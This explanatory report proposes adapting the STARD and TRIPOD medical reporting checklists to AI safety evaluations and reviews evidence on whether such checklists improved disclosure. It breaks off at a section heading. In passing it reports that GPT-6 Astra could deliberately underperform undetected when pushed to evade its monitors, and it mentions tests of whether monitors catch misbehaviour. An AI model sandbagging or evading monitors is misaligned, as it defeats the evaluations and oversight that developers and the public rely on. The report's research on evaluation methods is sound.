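# Reporting standards for AI safety evaluations modeled on medical diagnostic accuracy guidelines

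## What do STARD and TRIPOD ask for, and how does an AI safety evaluation resemble a medical test?

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a study must disclose. Medical researchers have written many, usually one for each type of study, and journals ask authors to follow them. STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, applies to studies that measure how well a medical test detects a disease. TRIPOD, the Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis, applies to studies of formulas that estimate a patient's risk. A paper's adherence to a guideline is the share of checklist items that the paper adequately discloses.

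AI developers also publish results from tests of whether their models are dangerous, and researchers have begun to propose checklists for reporting them. How much these checklists can borrow from medicine depends on how closely testing an AI model resembles testing a patient.

### AI safety evaluations and model reports

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, behaves badly, or has safeguards that work. The evaluator gives the model a set of cases, each a single test item or task. The model works through a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code it uses to carry out a task. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, then decides whether each output counts as correct, harmful or successful. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's strongest performance or the behavior under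 test.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, are a simple example. Some of the test requests were harmful. Others were benign but touched on sensitive subjects, and a good model should answer those. Anthropic found that the model rarely refused the benign requests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. To use that finding, a reader would want to know who or what judged a response undesirable, how often that judge was wrong, where the requests came from, and how large the difference was.

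Results like these appear in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 assesses the model's capabilities and describes tests of its safeguards, its honesty and its safety when it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the company's risk policy and compares the new model with one already on the market. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* includes tests of whether monitoring systems can catch the model misbehaving. These reports can be very long. The one covering Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong. A checklist would therefore be useful for ensuring that particular facts are present and that readers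 can find them, rather than for producing more text.

### A diagnostic accuracy study in one table

In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers give the same patients two tests for a disease or other state, called the target condition. The index test is the one whose accuracy they want to know. They compare its results with those of the reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition.

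*STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the results of a small study in which the index test was whether a patient feels pain when driving over speed bumps and the target condition was appendicitis.

| | Appendicitis | No appendicitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain over speed bumps | 33 | 21 | 54 |
| No pain | 1 | 9 | 10 |
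| Total | 34 | 30 | 64 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target condition that the test marks as positive. Of the 34 patients with appendicitis, 33 felt pain, so sensitivity was 33/34, or 97%. Specificity is the share of cases without the target condition that the test marks as negative. Of the 30 patients without appendicitis, 9 felt no pain, so specificity was 9/30, or 30%.

A test with this profile misses few cases of appendicitis, so a negative result helps a doctor rule out the disease. A positive result does little to confirm the disease, or "rule it in", because most patients without appendicitis also felt pain. Cohen and colleagues write that, in general, a test needs very high sensitivity to rule a disease out and very high specificity to rule it in.

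What a result means for a given patient also depends on prevalence, the true share of cases that have the target condition. In the table prevalence is 34/64, or 53%, and of the 54 patients who felt pain, 33 (61%) had appendicitis. Now suppose that a family doctor puts the same question to 1,000 patients with stomach pain, of whom only 50 have appendicitis. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, about 49 of those 50 would report pain, and so would 665 of the other 950. Only about 7% of the patients with a positive result would then have the disease. In general, with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*:

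share of positive results that are correct = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

The denominator is the share of all patients who test positive, which can differ greatly from the prevalence. In the family doctor's practice, 71% of patients would test positive and 5% would be ill, so using the rate of positive results as the rate of disease would overstate it by a factor of about 14.

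The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the setting changes, but in practice they can vary. In a study of exercise tests for coronary artery disease that Cohen and colleagues cite, sensitivity was 39% in patients with one diseased vessel, 58% in those with two and 77% in those with three. Because the test appears better in sicker patients, a sensitivity figure means little without a description of the patients studied.

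### What STARD covers

Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) note in *STARD 2015* that reports of accuracy studies often omitted how researchers had found their patients, whether every patient entered the final analysis, and whether the comparison group consisted only of healthy people. Each of these choices can distort the estimate of accuracy, and readers cannot detect the distortion if the paper does not mention the choice. A group of researchers and editors therefore published the first STARD list in 2003, in two dozen journals at once. It had 25 items and a flow diagram (*Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*).

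The 2015 revision of STARD has 30 items. The STARD group, which had grown to 85 members, including journalists and funders, proposed and endorsed changes in a two-round survey. A steering committee then settled the draft in Amsterdam. The group added several items in response to overstatement. Authors now have to state the intended use of the test and their hypotheses, explain how they chose the sample size, and give a registration number, the location of the full protocol and the sources of funding. Registration leaves a public record of studies that researchers start but never report.

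STARD's items follow the order of a scientific article. After the title, abstract and aims, the first large group (items 5 to 9) covers the patients: when researchers planned the data collection, who was eligible, how and where eligible patients were identified, and whether the study took all of them in turn, a random selection, or whoever was convenient. A study that compares severe cases with healthy volunteers tends to overstate a test's accuracy. STARD allows this design, but authors who follow the guideline have to report it.

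Items 10 to 13 cover the index test and the reference standard. Authors describe both in enough detail for others to repeat them and explain why they chose that reference standard. They also give the threshold, the score at which a result changes from negative to positive, and must say whether it was prespecified, meaning fixed and recorded before anyone saw the results. Researchers who choose the threshold afterwards can pick the value that makes the test look best, and later studies may then fail to find the same accuracy. Item 13 covers what the people reading each test already knew. If the doctors who establish the final diagnosis have seen the index test result, they may lean toward it, and the two tests will agree more than they should.

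The analysis items (14 to 18) deal with cases that do not fit the two-by-two table. Some tests give no clear answer for as many as 40% of patients, according to Cohen and colleagues, and dropping those patients can bias the estimates, as can missing results. In the results section, authors include a diagram of how many patients entered, left and completed the study, which shows whether everyone received the reference standard. In up to 26% of diagnostic studies, some patients did not receive it, most often where it was an invasive procedure. Authors also describe how severe the disease was, present the two-by-two table and give confidence intervals for their estimates. The table should contain counts as well as percentages because authors quite often miscalculate sensitivity and specificity. The remaining items cover harm from the testing, limitations, implications for practice, and the registration,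 protocol and funding already mentioned.

Some of the checklist items would suit any study of patients. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, an article about a related checklist, identifies those specific to test accuracy. They include the intended use of the test, the reference standard, the thresholds, what the people interpreting each test knew, missing results, and the accuracy estimates with their confidence intervals. These are the natural candidates to adapt for AI safety evaluations because they concern testing in general and have little to do with medicine.

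### How TRIPOD differs

A prediction model, such as the Framingham Risk Score for heart disease, weights several facts about a patient and combines them into a probability. Collins, Reitsma and colleagues published the first TRIPOD checklist in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (2015), after reviews had found poor reporting across cancer, diabetes and general medical journals. The checklist has 22 items, narrowed from 129 candidates.

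Many of those items match STARD's, but prediction models have an additional problem, called overfitting. If researchers measure a model's performance on the same patients they used to build it, the result will be too good, because the model has partly fitted chance features of that sample. Internal validation estimates the size of the problem by reusing the original sample, for example by building the model on one part and testing it on the rest. External validation applies the finished model, unchanged, to new patients, who may come from a later year, another country or a different kind of clinic. Under TRIPOD, researchers who validate a model report how the new patients and their setting differ from the original ones. Those who develop a model publish the complete formula so that others can run it.

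TRIPOD also covers two kinds of performance. Discrimination is how well the model separates people who have the outcome from people who do not. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. Among 100 patients given a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20 should have the outcome. A model can discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If it doubled everyone's true risk, it would still rank patients in the right order, but a doctor who relied on its figures would treat far too many of them. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to validation studies, recommends reporting at least discrimination and calibration, both with confidence intervals.

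### The versions for medical AI

Both checklists now have versions for artificial intelligence. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist with 27 items that apply to both older statistical methods and machine learning. Its glossary requires that no patient appear in both the training and evaluation data. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended TRIPOD+AI to the kind of model behind chatbots, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. For example, researchers report how they designed the prompts and, where people judge a model's answers, the judges' qualifications, their instructions and how far they agreed with each other.

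Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues did the same for STARD in September 2025, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, and the guideline has 18 new or modified items. One item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* concerns whether the test data have the mix of disease expected among the intended patients. Another concerns whether the researchers have stored the system's outputs so that others can audit them.

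All three deal with AI that does medical work, so they don't cover a test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that no existing medical guideline fits the most common kind of AI test, in which researchers try a named language model on a practical task. That seems too strong for healthcare, since TRIPOD-LLM has a category for assessing an existing model on a healthcare task, but it is true for law, programming and safety testing.

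### Disclosure is separate from quality

A paper can satisfy every item on these lists and still describe a bad study. Suppose the authors report that the doctors who made the final diagnosis had seen the index test results. This meets the STARD item on the subject, but their accuracy estimates are probably too high. Cohen and colleagues say that the item does not address whether such knowledge is desirable. Collins and colleagues wrote in 2015 that TRIPOD is not a tool for gauging the quality of a prediction model, and *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar warning.

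Reviewers judge a study's quality with separate tools from STARD and TRIPOD. The main one for diagnostic accuracy studies is QUADAS. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published its third version, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026. Reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question, then judge each accuracy estimate's risk of bias in four areas: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. For the first three, they also judge applicability, meaning whether the estimate bears on their question. The two kinds of tool depend on each other, since a reviewer cannot rate the risk of bias from a threshold chosen after seeing the results if the authors never said when they chose it.

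Researchers who measure adherence also separate the quality of reporting from the quality of the methods. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*, gave papers in one radiology journal a point for each adequately reported item and did not rate the methods themselves. The median paper scored 18.5 out of 29, which does not measure how many of the tests worked. An adherence score for a model report would have the same limit, because a developer could score high by carefully describing weak tests.

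### Two ways to map a safety evaluation onto a medical test

The comparison between medicine and AI works at two levels, and they differ in what plays the part of the patient.

| In a diagnostic accuracy study | Level one: testing the grader | Level two: testing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Index test | The grader | The whole evaluation, with its cases, harness, elicitation and grader |
| Patient | One output, the model's response to one case | The AI model |
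| Target condition | The output is harmful, or completes the task | The model has a dangerous capability or a tendency to behave badly |
| Reference standard | Human judgment | Often missing; the nearest substitutes are much stronger elicitation or the model's conduct after release |
| False negative | A harmful output passes as safe | A dangerous model passes as safe |

At level one, the resemblance is nearly exact. An automated grader returns a verdict on each output, and people judge some of the same outputs. The results from this human-labeled sample fill a two-by-two table, from which anyone can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. STARD's items carry over with little change, including those on thresholds, unclear results and whether the human raters had already seen the grader's verdict. Human judgment is a fallible reference standard, as are many of those that doctors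 use.

A diagnostic accuracy study measures a test's sensitivity and specificity, with prevalence as background, whereas a typical AI safety evaluation is meant to estimate prevalence itself, which here is how often a model produces harmful output. The evaluation is therefore closer to a survey of how common a disease is, carried out with a test whose accuracy somebody should have measured beforehand.

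A grader's errors can distort both the reported rate of harm and comparisons between models. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 20 are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It will flag 18 of the 20 harmful responses and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so the developer reports a rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. Suppose the next model gives 40 harmful responses out of 1,000. The grader flags 36 of those and 48 of the 960 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 8.4%. The true rate has doubled, but the reported rate has risen by only about a quarter, which a model report might reasonably describe as "somewhat more often". Readers can correct the distortion only if they have the grader's error rates.

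At level two, the whole evaluation is the index test and the model is the patient. Companies and governments make decisions at this level, and STARD's item on intended use is helpful here. A developer about to release a model usually wants to rule out a dangerous capability, so the evaluation needs high sensitivity, meaning that it should catch nearly every model that has the capability. Weak elicitation lowers sensitivity, because a capable model may fail under a poor harness. Gringras and Salahshoor similarly write that a capability claim which omits the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Ruling in a capability is easier. If a model breaks into a secured computer during a test without cheating or copying a known solution, it has the capability, no matter how many other attempts failed.

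A single model report doesn't provide enough data to calculate an evaluation's sensitivity. That would take many models, some with the dangerous capability and some without, and a reference standard to tell them apart. A model report usually covers one or two models, which is like assessing a medical test on one or two patients, and for rare dangers there may be no way to know whether those models have the capability. TRIPOD offers a more modest approach. A developer who uses test results to predict what a model will do after release can at least report how the test cases differ from real use and, later, whether the prediction was correct.

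AI safety evaluations differ from medical tests in two further ways that have no good equivalent in STARD. First, an AI model may perform badly on purpose, whereas a blood test does not depend on the patient's cooperation. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in tests where evaluators pushed it to evade its monitors. Second, publishing a full description of a weapons evaluation may help someone cause harm (an information hazard), while a full description of an index test rarely endangers anyone.

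The two levels are also connected, because a grader that misses half of the successful attempts at a dangerous task makes the whole evaluation less sensitive. A model that should have crossed the developer's threshold may then score below it, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell it from a harmless model.

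## Did medical papers disclose more after STARD and TRIPOD?

Papers on diagnostic tests disclosed somewhat more after STARD appeared in 2003, but nine years later the average paper in leading journals still left out more than a third of the checklist. Researchers who compared papers from before and after TRIPOD's launch in 2015 found almost no change in disclosure.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from before-and-after studies. Researchers collect papers published before and after a guideline's launch or a change in a journal's policy, and usually two people score how closely each paper follows the guideline. Comparing scores from the two periods shows whether reporting changed, but it is much weaker evidence that the checklist caused the change.

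### STARD's first ten years

Korevaar (2016), in *Increasing value in diagnostic research*, pooled 16 earlier evaluations of STARD adherence, covering 1,496 papers in fields such as glaucoma, orthopedics and obstetrics. Thirteen of the evaluations used the full 25-item list from 2003. The average number of items reported in each ranged from 9.1 to 14.3, so in most fields the typical paper reported about half of what STARD covers.

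Six of the evaluations gave separate scores for papers from before and after the launch. On average, the later papers reported 1.41 more items (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 2.18), or about 6% of the list. Every comparison showed an increase, though only three were statistically significant on their own. Six more evaluations reported trends in a form that Korevaar could not pool; one found a rise and four did not. The pooled figure also mostly reflects papers published soon after the launch. Of the 383 later papers, 349 came out in 2004 or 2005, and researchers had probably planned many of those studies before they could have read STARD.

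A later survey covered papers published longer after the checklist came out. Korevaar's team scored 112 papers from 2012 in twelve high-impact journals and compared them with papers from the same journals that an earlier team had scored.

| Year of the papers | Average items reported, of 25 |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 11.9 |
| 2004 | 13.6 |
| 2012 | 15.3 |

Over the whole period, the number of items reported rose by 3.4 on average (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.3). Half of that gain came in the four years around the launch and the rest over the next eight. Papers from 2012 varied widely, reporting between 6 and 23.5 items.

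All but one of the twelve journals endorsed STARD, meaning that they recommended or required it in their instructions to authors. Korevaar and Cohen (2015), in *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, write that they had expected such wide support to bring major improvements automatically, but it had not. More than 200 journals endorsed STARD at the time, and the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* now puts the number above 300. Endorsement is evidently easy to obtain and a poor measure of whether authors follow the guideline. Bossuyt and colleagues, who developed STARD, called the early gains small and the state of reporting "far from optimal".

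The gains also varied between fields. Maclean, Stone and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies*, scored 300 heart imaging studies. For each of the three imaging methods, they randomly selected 50 studies from 1995 to 2002 and 50 from 2004 to 2011.

| Imaging method | Adherence before STARD | Adherence after STARD |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 65.3% | 74.1% |
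| CT | 61.6% | 79.0% |
| SPECT (a scan that uses a radioactive tracer) | 71.9% | 71.5% |

All three groups of researchers had access to the same checklist, so its existence cannot be the whole explanation. SPECT papers started highest and had less room to improve, but at 72% they could still have improved considerably. Another possibility is that MRI and CT of the heart were newer methods, and researchers were improving their papers as the field matured.

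Obstetrics and gynecology differed in a similar way. In *The quality of reporting of primary test accuracy studies*, Selman, Morris and colleagues (2011) applied STARD to 195 obstetric and 105 gynecological studies they had already gathered for systematic reviews. Reporting improved significantly in obstetrics. The average also rose in gynecology, but only 17 of those studies came from after STARD's launch, so the rise could have been due to chance. Reporting of some items got worse in gynecology, including the index test's threshold and what the people reading each test already knew.

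### Encouragement and a mandate in two radiology journals

Most journals that endorse STARD only encourage authors to use it. A stricter policy might lead papers to disclose more, and a rough comparison is possible between two radiology journals. *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017. *Radiology* had endorsed STARD since its publication and in February 2016 made reporting checklists mandatory for all original research. The same team scored papers from 2015 and 2019 in both journals, using the same two readers and the same 29 items of the revised checklist.

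*Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* reports that the mean in *European Radiology* rose from 15.1 items in 42 papers to 16.3 in 72 papers. In *Radiology*, Stahl and colleagues found that the median rose from 18.0 items in 39 papers from 2015 to 19.5 in 27 papers from 2019. They estimated the difference at 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.3). Their effect size implies that a randomly chosen paper from 2019 would outscore one from 2015 about three times in four.

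Total scores rose by about 2 items at *Radiology* after its mandate and by about 1 at *European Radiology* after its encouragement. A mandate would be expected to have the larger effect, but the samples are too small to establish that it did. The standard deviations for *European Radiology* imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.1 items for its gain, which overlaps with the interval for *Radiology*. *Radiology* papers also scored higher in 2015, before the mandate, than *European Radiology* papers did in 2019, after two years of encouragement. Whatever already made *Radiology* papers more complete, such as stricter editors or more experienced authors, may also have made the new policy easier to carry out.

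The individual items give a better case for the mandate. The table shows the share of papers that adequately reported each one.

| Item | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 (encouraged) | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 (mandatory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram of patients | 21% | 50% | 38% | 96% |
| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience sample | 45% | 54% | 56% | 93% |
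| Patients' baseline characteristics | 55% | 61% | 62% | 93% |
| Objectives and hypotheses | 14% | 15% | 31% | 59% |
| Registration number | 2% | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Reference standard in enough detail to repeat it | 45% | 44% | 62% | 63% |
| Two-by-two table of results | 10% | 19% | 5% | 11% |
| Sample size and the reason for it | 7% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Handling of missing results | 29% | 25% | 31% | 22% |
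| Handling of unclear results | 17% | 6% | 28% | 22% |

Nearly all papers in *Radiology* came to include a flow diagram and report the type of sample and baseline characteristics. In *European Radiology*, the use of flow diagrams rose half as much, and reporting of the other two items hardly changed. Differences this large are hard to attribute to chance, even with 27 papers. They also seem to reflect an enforced policy, because an editor can easily spot a missing flow diagram and send the paper back.

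### The items that barely moved

The lower half of the table is discouraging, since the mandate covered those items as well as the flow diagram. Three of the 27 *Radiology* papers from 2019 explained their sample size, and three printed the two-by-two table that lets readers check sensitivity and specificity. Papers in both journals became slightly less likely to explain how the researchers handled missing or unclear results.

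Timing explains some of this. Researchers choose a sample size and register a study before they collect any data, but many probably first open the checklist when they submit the paper. By then, those who never calculated a sample size can only report that they didn't. Korevaar therefore recommends using STARD from the design stage onward.

That explanation doesn't fit the two-by-two table. Any author who has calculated sensitivity and specificity already has the four counts, and printing them takes a few lines. Perhaps authors thought the percentages were enough and editors did not object. The two readers may also have been strict about what counts as a table, since other teams scored this item very differently. In the evaluations that Korevaar pooled, the share of papers with a cross-tabulation ranged from 2% to 99%, with a median of 65%.

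When a paper does not mention missing or unclear results, readers cannot tell whether the study had none or the authors dropped them without saying so. Stahl and colleagues had the same problem with the item on why the authors chose their reference standard, which applies only if alternatives exist. They could not tell an omission from a study with no alternative, so they removed the item and scored 29 items instead of 30. A checklist for AI safety evaluations could easily avoid this problem by having developers write "none" where nothing was missing or excluded.

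Papers also described the reference standard less often than the index test, and the mandate did not correct this. In *Radiology* in 2019, all 27 papers described the index test in enough detail for others to repeat it, but only 63% did so for the reference standard. Thresholds appeared in 70% of papers for the index test and 30% for the reference standard. Most papers (78%) reported whether the people reading the index test knew the patient's other results, and 37% reported this for the people applying the reference standard. Korevaar found this pattern in the older literature too, for all six items that cover both tests.

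The reason may be that authors set out to study the index test and see the reference standard as background. Yet sensitivity and specificity depend on both. If a poorly applied reference standard misclassifies patients, correct index test results will be counted as errors. AI developers who check an automated grader against human judgment could easily make the same omission by describing the grader at length and the human raters only briefly.

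### TRIPOD

Adherence to TRIPOD's items was low before the guideline's launch. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus, Damen and colleagues, 2018) examined 146 papers from that period, covering 170 prediction models in 37 fields of medicine. The median paper adhered to 44% of the items that applied to it, with a range of 16% to 81%.

The omissions were often basic. Authors gave the full formula for only 17% of the models, so in most cases a doctor could not use the paper to calculate a patient's risk. They reported discrimination for 79% of the models and calibration for 29%, but gave complete figures on both for 14%. Authors did far better on items that call for general discussion, with 96% of the reports including an overall interpretation of the results and 88% discussing limitations.

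Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, compared 32 papers from 2012 to 2014 with 38 from 2016 and 2017, leaving out 2015 as a transition year. The papers came from the seven general medical journals with the highest impact factors. Average adherence to TRIPOD was 74% before and 76% after, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 7). Sixteen items improved, 17 got worse and 3 stayed the same, which is about what random variation would produce if nothing had changed overall.

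Reporting improved on some important items. The share of papers giving the full formula rose from 27% to 42%, and the share reporting calibration rose from 66% to 87%. Over the same period, the share that adequately described the patients fell from 50% to 37%.

Any effect of TRIPOD that the overall average hid should have appeared among authors who knew the checklist. About half of the later papers cited TRIPOD, and they scored no better than the rest. Neither did papers in the journals that had published TRIPOD or in the three journals that required it. The last comparison is weak because the researchers took the requirements from the journals' instructions at the time of writing and did not know which journals had already enforced them in 2016 and 2017.

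Five papers included a completed checklist as a supplement, and independent readers judged that these reported an average of 80% of the items completely. A completed checklist therefore doesn't guarantee complete reporting. The sample is very small, and authors who volunteer a checklist may be more careful anyway. Even so, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues recommend that journals require authors to publish one.

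These journals may already have reported well, leaving little room to improve, or two years may have been too short. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses both possibilities. It scored 121 papers from leading obstetric journals and a few general ones. Median adherence was 43.9% for 2011 to 2015, which left much room to improve, and 46.7% for 2016 to 2020. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the later papers had up to five years to improve. Yearly figures rose somewhat from 2018 to 2020, so a slow effect remains possible. As in the older papers, calibration was often missing. Of the 111 studies for which it was relevant, 87% reported discrimination and 18% reported calibration.

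These figures mostly concern older statistical methods, and Heus and colleagues excluded machine learning models from their survey. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, by Koçak, Köse and colleagues, combined reviews that had applied a separate checklist to AI studies in medical imaging. It found "considerable reporting gaps", which suggests that AI researchers do not routinely disclose everything.

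### How far the raters agreed

All these scores depend on someone's judgment of whether a description is adequate. Both radiology studies measured how often their two readers agreed before they settled their differences. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for *European Radiology*, conventionally called moderate, and 0.70 for *Radiology*, called substantial. The readers' raw agreement was nearly the same in both studies, at 86% in the first and 85% in the second, so the difference in kappa comes from the estimates of chance agreement. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 67% for the first study and 51% for the second.

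In both studies, the readers initially disagreed on about one score in seven. The checklist has 33 scores, so they disagreed on four to five per paper, which is more than the total improvement in either journal. The comparison over time can still be valid, because the readers resolved their disagreements in meetings and random errors largely cancel out over dozens of papers. A consistent bias would not cancel out, however. The readers knew each paper's publication year and may have scored later papers more generously if they expected them to be better.

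Comparisons between research teams are less reliable because teams apply the checklist differently. For STARD's item on the study population, some teams in Korevaar's review required only the criteria for including and excluding patients, while others also required the setting and location. Among the studies that Stahl and colleagues summarize, the maximum score ranges from 21 to 34, depending on which version of the checklist the researchers used, which items they dropped and whether they counted sub-items separately.

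TRIPOD scores are particularly sensitive to such rules because a paper earns the point for an item only if it reports every part. The item on the abstract has 12 parts, so an abstract with 11 of them scores zero. Heus and colleagues found complete abstracts for only 2% of models, a figure that probably makes the abstracts look worse than they were. Scoring may also explain some of the gap between their 44% and the 74% that Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues found in papers from roughly the same period. Another possible explanation is that leading journals publish better reports, although Heus and colleagues found no relationship between a journal's impact factor and adherence in their own sample.

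An adherence figure is therefore most useful when the same people apply the same rules to two groups of papers. Scores for AI developers' model reports will have the same problem, and a claim that one company discloses 60% of a checklist is hard to interpret without the scoring rules.

### Why before-and-after studies cannot isolate the guideline's effect

Even if the scores are accurate and reporting did improve, the guideline is only one possible cause. The most obvious alternative is that authors were improving anyway. Selman and colleagues credit both STARD and a growing general awareness of the need for accurate reports. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues mention other developments of the previous decade, including an earlier guideline for studies of tumor markers and several series of articles on how to build prediction models. They also compared the older papers with later ones that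 did not cite TRIPOD, and found the same rise of 2 percentage points. The checklist therefore probably contributed little even to this small rise, although authors can follow a guideline without citing it.

Korevaar's comparison of 2000, 2004 and 2012 has only one measurement from before STARD's launch, so it cannot rule out a steady improvement that began in the 1990s. The cardiac imaging study by Maclean and colleagues covers many years before and after the launch. After adjusting for the journals' impact factors, they found that adherence was level in the years before 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. A change in trend at the launch is better evidence that STARD helped than a difference between two averages, but it is not conclusive. Something else that changed around 2003 could have caused it, and the lack of any change in SPECT papers counts against a simple effect.

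A change in the mix of studies can also raise the average. In Korevaar's survey of 2012, studies that recruited all their patients in the same way reported 16.8 items on average, while studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately reported 12.1. If the share of the first kind grew by 30 percentage points, the overall average would rise by about 1.4 items (0.30 × 4.7), as much as the pooled gain after STARD, even if neither kind of study reported more than before. No one has shown that a shift of that size happened, but smaller ones are common. The mix also changed in the TRIPOD study of seven journals, where the share of papers about predicting future outcomes, rather than diagnosing a present condition, rose from 59% to 89%.

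Researchers have also compared journals that adopted STARD with those that did not. Stahl and colleagues list three such studies, on magnetic resonance imaging, pathology and CT scans of the heart's arteries. In each, papers in the adopting journals scored 1.1 to 1.3 items higher. These comparisons avoid the problem of trends over time, but well-run journals may be more likely both to adopt a checklist and to publish complete papers. Maclean and colleagues found that adherence had more to do with a journal's impact factor than with whether its instructions mentioned STARD.

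The strongest design would combine the two approaches by measuring the change in a journal that adopts a policy and subtracting the change in a similar journal that does not. The radiology studies come close to this, and the gain in *Radiology*, which had a mandate, exceeded the gain in *European Radiology* by about one item. But *European Radiology* had changed its own policy in the meantime, so this difference reflects the effect of a mandate compared with encouragement, and the effect of having any policy remains unknown.

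STARD was also revised in October 2015, and the team scored the 2015 papers in both journals against the new list, although most of their authors could not have seen it. Some of the later improvement may therefore reflect the new list becoming available to everyone, regardless of the journal's policy. Randomly assigning papers or journals to a checklist would solve most of these problems.

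## What gets authors to follow a checklist, and does the research itself improve?

Authors disclose more when someone who knows the checklist compares it with their paper and asks them for whatever is missing. In randomized trials, asking authors to fill in a checklist themselves, or reminding a journal's usual reviewers about it, has had little effect. It is less clear whether checklists improve the research itself, and there is almost no evidence on whether they make results easier to reproduce.

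These trials randomly assigned manuscripts to different handling by the journal, which avoids the main weakness of the before-and-after studies of STARD and TRIPOD. Most tested CONSORT, a checklist for randomized trials of treatments, or ARRIVE, a checklist for animal experiments, but the editorial steps would be much the same for a checklist on diagnostic tests or AI safety evaluations.

### Asking authors to complete the checklist

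The mildest policy a journal can adopt is to endorse a checklist. Cochrane's *CONsolidated Standards Of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, a systematic review from 2012, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was in the reporting of allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who enroll patients from knowing which treatment comes next. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials described it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals.

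None of the 50 evaluations was an experiment, and fewer than 8% adjusted for other differences between the groups they compared. Cochrane also counted everything from a recommendation to a mandatory checklist as endorsement, so the pooled result cannot show which policy worked.

In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019), Hair, Macleod and colleagues tested one of the stricter policies at PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal. Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to the journal's normal process or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. An email told authors in the second group that their paper could not advance without the checklist, and asked for the page on which they had addressed each item. In fact, the journal let papers through if the authors ignored two requests. Even so, about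 90% of the accepted papers in this group had a checklist, though nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained readers scored them without knowing which group each belonged to. No paper in either group reported all 38 of ARRIVE's subitems. The median paper reported 39.5% of the applicable subitems in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Only one subitem differed significantly between the groups. In the checklist group, 74% of papers described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, compared with 52% in the other group. Such details are easy to add to a finished paper. About 19% of papers in each group reported blinding, meaning that the people assessing the outcome did not know which animals had received the treatment.

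The results are still consistent with a small general effect. Of the 38 subitems, 29 had a higher rate in the checklist group and 6 had a lower one, and the average difference was about 2.5 percentage points. Hair and colleagues had designed the trial to detect much larger changes in single items because they thought small ones would not justify the extra work for authors. Papers in the checklist group also spent longer in the editorial office, with a median of 9 days instead of 6.

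Authors' own statements about compliance are unreliable too. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a nationwide survey, looked at 250 animal studies from 2018. Authors claimed to follow ARRIVE in 18 of the papers, but none came close to full compliance. Three included a completed checklist, but the answers did not always match the paper.

### Reminding reviewers and adding an expert

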